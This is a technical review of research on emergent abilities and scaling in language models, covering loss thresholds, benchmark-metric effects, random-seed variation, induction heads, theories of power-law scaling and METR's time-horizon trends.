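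Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of changing the metric. They trained more than 30 models with the same design and tokeniser on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. During training, the team tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens.

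Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. A further 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, all stayed close to chance on those four benchmarks.

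One comparison in these results counts against a purely metric-based explanation. RACE, a reading test, uses multiple-choice questions in much the same format as MMLU, with solved examples in the prompt and the same scoring rule. RACE scores rose from the beginning while MMLU scores stayed flat, and the shared scoring rule cannot explain that difference. Du and colleagues suspect that the cause is difficulty, because RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer and MMLU requires the model to know it.

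Du and colleagues also re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score. The probability stayed flat until about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25.

This exposes a weakness in the LaMDA test. A model that assigns all its probability to one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, because it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. If a larger model is no better at identifying the answer but spreads its probability evenly, the Brier score halves to 0.75. The curve would show smooth progress even though the model had only become less confident. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks. Some of the smooth improvement that replaced LaMDA's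 jumps may therefore not reflect greater ability at the tasks.

The curves bend at a loss of 2.2 and the scores then climb gradually, so the results do not establish the sharp transition that Schaeffer's definition of emergence requires. For GSM8K the team reported only exact match, so the p^L argument may still explain that case. The 2.2 threshold also comes from one mixture of text and one tokeniser, and it could differ for a model trained with others.

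A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If training data are fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N0/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor and N0 and α are positive constants. An ability that appears when the loss drops below η then requires a model of at least this size:

N = N0 · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With α near 0.35, about the value in the refitted Chinchilla law, halving the gap between the threshold η and the floor multiplies the required model size by about seven. So even if loss thresholds are real and stable, a small error in estimating the threshold or the floor leads to a large error in predicting which model will cross the threshold.

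### Forecasting scores from smaller models

If jumps come only from how benchmarks are scored, forecasters should be able to predict them by extrapolating the quantity that improves smoothly to a larger model and converting it into the benchmark's score. When Wei wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. He noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviour could not be predicted even from models with half the compute.

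Converting per-token accuracy to an exact-match score magnifies small forecasting errors. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.90 on ten-token answers and the model achieves 0.93, the forecaster will predict an exact-match score of 35 percent and observe 48 percent. The conversion also assumes that token errors are independent, which adds to the uncertainty.

Multiple-choice scoring also weakens the correlation between models' scores and training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they first measured how closely compute tracked the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation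 was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. A multiple-choice test allows only the listed options, so the next step divides the correct answer's probability by the total for all of them. After that step, only 40 percent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlations again. The same ordering of metrics held in at least 82 percent of comparisons across benchmarks, model families and statistics.

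A larger model can score worse on a multiple-choice question even when it gives the right option a higher probability, because the probability of a wrong option can rise more. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong ones 0.01. The right option has 40 percent of the four options' combined probability, and the model gets the point. A larger model gives the right option 0.03, a plausible wrong one 0.05, and the other two 0.01 each. The right option's share drops to 30 percent, and the larger model loses the point because a wrong option now has the highest probability.

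Forecasting the score therefore requires knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which scaling laws for the loss on correct text do not predict. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it tracked compute no better than the correct option's share of the probability did. This result qualifies the *Mirage* paper's advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting. Such a metric can make average performance improve gradually instead of jumping, while performance on individual questions remains unpredictable.

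Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and colleagues (2024) in which averages over dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than single tasks did. Lourie's group reported in 2025 that as few as 39 percent of single tasks improve predictably. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as showing that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate well. So even when such a law fits the small models well, it is by default more likely to fail than to hold at the next scale.

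Several groups have responded by forecasting benchmark scores from pretraining loss instead of from compute or data, as Du's team did. Lourie and colleagues include Snell and colleagues (2024), who studied forecasting by finetuning, in this line of work. The evidence for this approach is stronger when all the models share their training text. But if a score stays flat until the loss reaches some unknown threshold, the approach cannot predict the rise without another signal from models that have not reached that threshold.

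Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, attempt something more modest. Given the compute that went into pretraining, they estimate how high the best models score after their developers have finished all further training. They use thousands of open models and six benchmarks, and for each benchmark they fit a curve that should have 98 percent of the models below it:

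q(z) = y0 + H/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y0 is the score at the bottom of the curve, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. The formula describes an S-curve for a benchmark with a floor and a ceiling. At 10^24 FLOP, it gives scores of 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54 percent on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and 42 percent on GPQA's science questions.

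The team tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next three months. With a perfect curve, 2 percent of the newer models would lie above it. The actual share differed from 2 percent by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and by no more than two points on four of the six benchmarks. The average error was 2.4 points for more flexible curves and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On the mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the old curve, most clearly in the earliest comparison, so the score attainable for a given amount of pretraining was rising.

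These numbers give the share of models above the line, and a line can have the right share above it while being several points off for a particular model. The small advantage over the flat line also means that much of the success comes from how little the top scores changed in three months. Zhang and colleagues limited each test to the range of compute that both periods covered, so they measured how long a curve stays valid but not how well it would predict a model larger than any in the data.

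Their results help to explain why single-model forecasts go wrong. Before further training, models pretrained with more compute often scored lower on benchmarks than those pretrained with less. The upper limit on scores after further training rose with compute much more consistently. Pretrained models were already close to that limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. A low score before further training may mean that a model lacks the necessary knowledge, or only that it has not yet been trained to use that knowledge.

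Patel and colleagues look for a signal in how a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution, without having the model solve the problem itself. A model that would never generate the solution might still assign high probability to its crucial steps. From each pass through a solution, the team computes 80 statistics, such as how often the model ranks the expert's token first, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model's prediction is uncertain. In the main experiment, three strong open models wrote the "expert" solutions.

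They tested the method on 18 reasoning models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They chose the best combination of statistics on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two, repeating this for every split. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave 0.36. The best single statistic, usually agreement with the expert on rare tokens, gave 0.54, which fits the suspicion that a few tokens carry most of the information about reasoning.

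The poor result for loss is compatible with Du's finding that equal loss means equal scores, because Du's models were all trained on the same text, while these 18 come from six families that differ in their data and in their training after pretraining. Loss can be a good guide to scores among models that share a training recipe even if it is a bad one across recipes, so researchers need to know how models were trained to interpret their loss.

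A correlation of 0.81 is useful for choosing among existing models, but it does not forecast a larger model's score. Patel and colleagues extended trends from early in a training run to a point with 18 times the compute, and report roughly half the error of other methods. They could also rank 25 candidate collections of training text for a one-billion-parameter model, using about a ten-thousandth of the compute that direct testing would need. An 18-fold range is useful to a developer in the middle of a run, but it is less than half the gap between the two largest Gopher models, where the MMLU jump appeared.

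### What re-scoring can settle

Re-scoring the same model answers with a different rule can determine whether a particular jump depends on the scoring rule, and it did so for GPT-3's arithmetic. It requires the original answers or probabilities, which outsiders did not have for PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so many of the jumps reported in 2022 were never tested this way. When Du's team re-scored its own models on MMLU, the flat stretch in their scores remained.

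The metric explanation cannot determine which score matters, because that depends on the use. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the case that worries safety researchers most, a dangerous ability that appears without warning. A smooth metric would give warning only if someone also knew which value corresponds to a working attack or weapon. None of the forecasts described here provides that value.

A smooth score also does not prove that a model learned smoothly. Suppose models learn to add by mastering the carry one column at a time, and they master each column quite suddenly, at a different scale. The average number of wrong digits would fall in several small steps, but four models spread over a 500-fold range of sizes would show a gentle slope. To see the steps, researchers would need to score each column separately at many checkpoints from one training run.

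## Repeated training runs: single skills learned abruptly under a smooth loss

Each point on a plot of scores against model size usually comes from a single training run, because repeating large runs many times would cost too much. A run starts with random parameters and uses its training text in a shuffled order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Changing the seed produces another model of the same size, trained on the same text, that may have different abilities. So when a skill is missing at one size and present at the next, the cause may be either the size or the random seed.

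Suppose a training run either learns a skill or doesn't, and its chance of learning it is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a clean jump, where the smaller models fail and all the larger ones succeed. There is also a 41 percent chance that some larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. In either case, the researcher would need many runs at each size to see that the odds rise steadily.

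### Two clusters of outcomes

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the models wrote their answers with the last digit first and were given markers for lining up the digits. The test used 40-digit numbers, so a model could pass only if its method worked on numbers longer than those in training.

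At many model sizes, the results fell into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy one. As the models became wider or deeper, the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one. The average accuracy and the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy rose more gradually. A researcher with one run per size would mostly see the most common result, and therefore a jump. With the same data and training settings, some seeds produced sharp jumps and others produced nearly straight lines.

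One change was sudden even across all the seeds. Runs that succeeded on long sums first appeared when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Success became the most common result only at larger sizes, so training one model at each size would overstate how large a model has to be to have the skill at all.

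The team re-scored the answers by the largest loss on any one token, averaged over the test sums. This measure has no threshold, yet the two clusters remained, so they are not simply a product of all-or-nothing scoring. The choice of measure still matters somewhat, because errors are rare in these answers and an average over all tokens would have hidden them.

Seed variation may also explain the dips that Wei pointed to, where scores fall over several model sizes before they climb. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. Accuracy kept improving among the runs that scored above 50 percent, and the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded at the middle widths. Nobody has checked whether the dips in large language models have the same cause.

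Runs can also cluster around two rival solutions. The team trained small models, with 80 seeds per setting, to turn statements into questions. Every training example fitted both of two possible rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. Only the second rule is correct English, and the two give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In one setting, models with three layers scored around 70 percent on such sentences. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. Comparing a single run at each depth could therefore have shown either a large improvement or a large decline.

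### Simulated reruns of a language model

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models from scratch dozens of times, so they simulated reruns with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mix they tested.

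With 5 percent MMLU questions in the training mix, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10 percent, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, every run scored around 25 percent or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that point with only 10 percent. The losses on the MMLU answers also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001), but the losses on the training text had a smooth distribution with one peak across the 80 runs.

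However, many models in the upper cluster had learned little more than the answer format. The models near zero scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they had failed to name a valid option. The MMLU jumps reported in 2022 started from chance accuracy, so a split between invalid answers and guesses does not explain them. The 80 runs also shared nearly all their pretrained parameters, so they show how luck affects relearning a format but provide little evidence of how much full pretraining runs would differ.

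### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

If models learn skills abruptly, researchers should be able to see this within a single training run by saving copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way. The best-known example concerns attention heads, of which a transformer has many. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and passes along information from them in proportion to those weights. The full grid of weights for a text is called the head's attention pattern.

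Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head can then attend to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current one. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

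Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss briefly fell faster, producing a small bump in the loss curve. Most skills are needed too rarely to produce such a bump. They expect that the effect of learning arithmetic, for instance, would be microscopic on the loss curve.

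The new skill also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the first "Mrs Potter". The models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now gave more probability to another "Dursley".

Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, so the team changed the network to let a head weigh each token partly by its predecessor, which makes induction possible in one layer. One-layer models then gained the ability, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing induction heads from trained small models also eliminated most of the advantage on later tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this removal test shows the finished model depends on the heads, but only the altered networks provide evidence about whether the formation of the heads caused the ability. For large models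 the evidence is correlational, and some of it is based on 15 checkpoints.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same coincidence in a smaller, controlled study. Its transformer's accuracy on a two-choice task stayed at 50 percent, then rose suddenly to 99.99 percent as induction circuits formed.

### Skills that arrive at random moments

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia, an open series of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used nine new seeds at each size, so later work could compare ten runs per size, including the original. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of the run.

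Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, searched these checkpoints for when each run acquired a skill. In their main test, they prompted the model with a string followed by the same string without its last token, and counted the skill as acquired once the missing token was the model's most likely continuation. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million acquired it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, though runs of the same size acquired it at very different times.

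The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. Neighbouring checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so the rise took no more than 0.7 percent of the run. The team found similar changes when the models had to continue a numbered list, complete a word that had appeared earlier, or work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

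These results come from single prompts. Different prompts for the same skill crossed the threshold at different times, even within one run, so a benchmark that averages many prompts would show a more gradual rise. The team suspects that a model learns a method at one point in training and learns when to apply it at other points. In the 410-million-parameter models, the attention heads that mattered most for different copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance. This is consistent with the prompts sharing a method, though in one run the overlap was only 1.4 times chance.

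### Putting a later attention pattern into an earlier model

To find out what changed when the model acquired the skill, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had it with the one just before. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's pattern at a time with the later version, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They ranked the heads by this increase and replaced the patterns of up to 16 at once. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the skill without changing its parameters.

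The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed to use the information once its heads attended to the right places. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that models gradually form internal features before they suddenly master a task. This differs from "grokking", where a model first memorises its training examples and only later does well on new ones, because here the model also does poorly on its training data until the jump.

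For copying, however, the transplanted pattern is a large part of the solution, since it points to the token the model must repeat. The test supports the claim that attention was the bottleneck for these simple skills. Extending the claim to a skill such as algebra would be riskier, because finding the relevant text is only a small part of the work. Baherwani and colleagues call it an open question whether the findings hold for more sophisticated skills and larger models.

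They examined the bottleneck directly with a synthetic task. The model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits: 0 if their sum is even, 1 if it is odd. If the three bits are 1, 0 and 1, for example, the sum is 2 and the output is 0. The three positions that determine a given output bit stay the same throughout training, but the model isn't told which of the 560 possible sets of three they are. A model that uses only two of the three positions still predicts the output bit no better than a coin toss.

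The loss of a one-layer transformer stayed on long plateaus and dropped each time the model learned one output bit. In the drop the team examined closely, two heads simultaneously concentrated their attention weights on the right positions. Different seeds learned the bits in different orders. When the team added a bonus to the attention weights of the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task almost at once. With eight relevant positions per bit, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with it finished in under 1,000.

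Longer inputs make the search harder. In one task, models had to predict a row of cells, each determined by a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. When the row had 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps. More attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. That may be partly why larger models acquire skills earlier.

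How hard a task is to learn depends on the network as well as the data. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed, learned way of mixing positions, learned the parity task about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the rows of cells. When a model trained on next-token prediction fails to learn such a task, the cause may therefore be the network design rather than the objective.

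### Why averages vary so little

This randomness hardly shows in the usual summary figures. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both of them 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in their loss. On individual questions, however, the runs agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

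A calculation reconciles the two results. If a score depended equally on 1,000 independent skills, and each run had a 50% chance of learning each one, the score would typically vary between runs by only 1.6 percentage points. Two runs could still differ on half the skills. Chance can therefore determine which skills a particular model learns without changing its overall score much.

Some skills appear at more consistent times across runs than others. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of every size and seed began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, close to the start of the period in which induction heads formed in Olsson's study. Simple copying within a text helps prediction almost everywhere, so every run trains it constantly, while chance has more effect on when rarer or more intricate skills appear.

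### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how many abrupt gains could produce the smooth power law of the loss. They assume that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta, and that a model either has one or lacks it. Models learn them in order of usefulness, and how often text calls on each one falls as a power of its rank. In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one skill. The share of tokens that need skill number k is:

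p(k) = k^(−(a+1)) / ζ(a+1)

Here a is a positive constant, and ζ(a+1) is the sum 1 + 2^(−(a+1)) + 3^(−(a+1)) + …, which makes the shares add up to 1. If the model lacks a skill, its loss on the tokens that need it is b. Once it has the skill, the loss on them is c. A model with the first n skills has an average loss above c only because of the skills it still lacks:

excess loss = (b − c) · [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …] ≈ (b − c) / (a · ζ(a+1)) · n^(−a)

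The last step replaces the sum with the area under the curve k^(−(a+1)) from n onward, which is n^(−a)/a. The excess loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills. If each skill uses the same number of parameters, the excess loss is also a power law in model size, with the same exponent a.

The table shows, for two values of a, the share of tokens whose skill the model still lacks. The larger value makes the arithmetic easy, and the smaller is the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia's loss.

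| Skills learned | Skill missing, a = 1 | Skill missing, a = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% of tokens | 92% of tokens |
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 54% |

If lacking a skill adds 2 units of loss on the tokens that need it, a model with a = 1 that has learned ten skills has an excess loss of 0.116. Learning the eleventh skill lowers the average loss by 0.010, which might be visible, while learning the 1,001st lowers it by about a millionth of a unit. In both cases, the loss on the tokens that need the new skill drops by 2 units. Progress is far slower with a = 0.083, where halving the excess loss takes more than 4,000 times as many skills.

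This also suggests why scores rise steeply on some benchmarks and gradually on others. If the skills a test requires are close together on the list, models will acquire them at about the same scale and the score will jump. The score will rise gradually if the skills are far apart. In principle, someone who knew how often a skill helps predict the training text could forecast when models will acquire it.

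### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data built to satisfy it, a set of 500 parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Networks learned each problem suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Even on this data, loss fell faster with training steps than the theory predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of about 0.29, because the networks learned rare problems faster than expected.

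The results for language were less clear. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes token by token, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens draw on many skills at once. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a smooth curve can always be attributed to many skills learned at different sizes. They concede that smooth learning throughout might be a simpler explanation. They also note that the sharp drops might be noise, which only repeated runs with different seeds could rule out. The later Pythia reruns partly address this concern, since the same kinds of skill appeared abruptly in run after run.

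The team also tried to count skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. It put two tokens together if improving either prediction would change the model's parameters in a similar way. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing numbered sequences. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial parity data, the same method gave about 1.1 when the true exponent was 1.4. The prediction of 1.08 also comes from a power law for the total loss, although the theory concerns only the loss above a floor. The refitted Chinchilla law includes a floor and has a size exponent of 0.35, which would imply 1.35. The measurement is too rough to distinguish 1.08 from 1.35, so it provides little support for the theory.

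A different prediction fits the measurements less well. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, the exponent for how loss falls with data should be a/(a+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for model size. Kaplan's team instead found a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for size (0.076), as did the refit of Chinchilla (0.366 and 0.348). Before that refit, Michaud and colleagues judged the published exponents too messy to settle the question, though they thought DeepMind's slightly favoured their prediction.

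Two of the assumptions also look too simple. Frequency alone cannot determine when a model learns a skill, because Baherwani's models learned equally frequent patterns easily or not at all, depending on the length of the input. A skill can also look sudden even if the model learns it gradually. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple layered networks, describes a model in which the strength of each skill follows an S-curve during training. When two layers multiply each other's output, each grows slowly while the other is weak, so progress starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off. The power law in the frequencies is also an assumption. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) instead derives power-law scaling from obstacles to learning whose heights follow an exponential distribution.

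### A rival account without separate skills

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the power law by the limited space a language model has to represent tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, but the width is at most a few thousand. Only as many vectors as the width can be at right angles to one another, so the rest must overlap, which is called superposition. When vectors overlap, one token's signal interferes with the predictions for others and raises the loss.

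For v vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least (v − m)/(m(v − 1)), which is close to 1/m when v is much larger than m. With 50,000 vectors, this minimum is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00023 in 4,000. If the loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, that loss is roughly inversely proportional to the width m.

The team tested this in a small network that compresses and reconstructs artificial features. When the network stored only the most frequent features, which is essentially the situation the quantization model describes, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When the network stored all the features with overlaps, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width for a wide range of frequency distributions. In this account, every feature improves a little as the network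 gets wider.

In four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps fell roughly as one over the width. The size-dependent part of the loss fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. For Chinchilla, Liu and colleagues inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. The theory matches real models better than the quantization model has, but it covers less, since it does not explain how loss falls with data or training steps. The artificial network also has no transformer layers, and to reach an exponent near 1 for real models, the team had to assume that the loss from processing in those layers shrinks at a similar rate.

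Superposition and abruptly learned skills can coexist. A wider model's loss could fall mainly because its vectors interfere less, while a few of its attention heads suddenly learn useful patterns at random times. A smooth power law is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that learning consists of many hidden jumps. Separating the two effects would require per-token losses from many seeds at each model size. The Pythia reruns provide these only up to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten runs at 7 billion parameters, but its checkpoints are not public.

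## Records of released models: exponential trends, S-curves and sudden rises

The claim that AI progress is exponential usually rests on records of released models, which are looser evidence than a training series. Researchers score the models that companies have released and plot the scores by release date. These records include the largest and best models, which outsiders cannot study in controlled series. But the records are not designed experiments, and the models in them differ in much more than scale.

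### From compute to calendar time

A power law in compute turns into an exponential in time whenever compute itself grows exponentially. If developers multiply training compute by g every year, then C = C0·g^t after t years, and the loss is

L = a·C^(−b) = a·C0^(−b) · e^(−b·ln(g)·t)

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, this growth multiplies the loss by 5^(−0.05) = 0.923 each year, a fall of about 8 percent, so halving the loss would take 8.6 years. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.178, so it would drop by 25 percent a year.

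The exponential trend lasts only as long as the growth in compute. Under the same scaling law, if developers doubled their compute each year, the loss would fall by 3.4 percent a year instead of 8.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Companies rarely publish the loss of their models, so public records measure performance on tasks instead. The best-known record comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers proposed the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model succeeds at it 50 percent of the time.

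METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It gives each model tools, runs it six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

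P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^β = 1/4, so it equals h·4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model spends on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This fits poorly with the idea that a model has the same risk of failure in every minute of every task.

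| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

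The first five rows come from the January update by METR (2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026). In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, so the January figures for the newest models are somewhat too high.

For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted their time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not try to fit an S-curve, because growth has not yet slowed and the early, near-exponential part of such a curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

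### Seven months, four months or three

The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting date and the set of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95 percent intervals for the middle row.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 (old estimates for models before 2023) |
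| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the new tasks, these rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year. Both columns suggest that progress sped up, but switching to the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 34 days with no change in the models. The switch made the trend line steeper because it lowered the measured horizons of two early models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35 and 57 percent and raised that of a later model, GPT-5, by 55 percent.

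The estimated doubling time also depends on which models are compared. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days. Starting instead from o3, which came out seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a doubling time of 158 days.

Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks whose times METR had only estimated. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. Multiplying all horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic plot but doesn't change its slope, which determines the doubling time. The slope would change if the error grew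 with task length. For example, if METR assigned its strongest testers to the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the true trend is faster. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

Equal multiples of human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how difficulty rises with human time from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, instead of assuming the shape of the relation. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes, so the rapid trend since 2024 passes through this flat range, which explains some of its speed. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm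 of time, so the flat range cannot explain the gains after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The ceiling of the task suite

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to locate the point where it succeeds half the time, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The enlarged suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. As a result, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

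Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, though she did not take the exact number literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, was more cautious, arguing that the model was clearly better than its predecessors but nobody could say by how much, so the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact.

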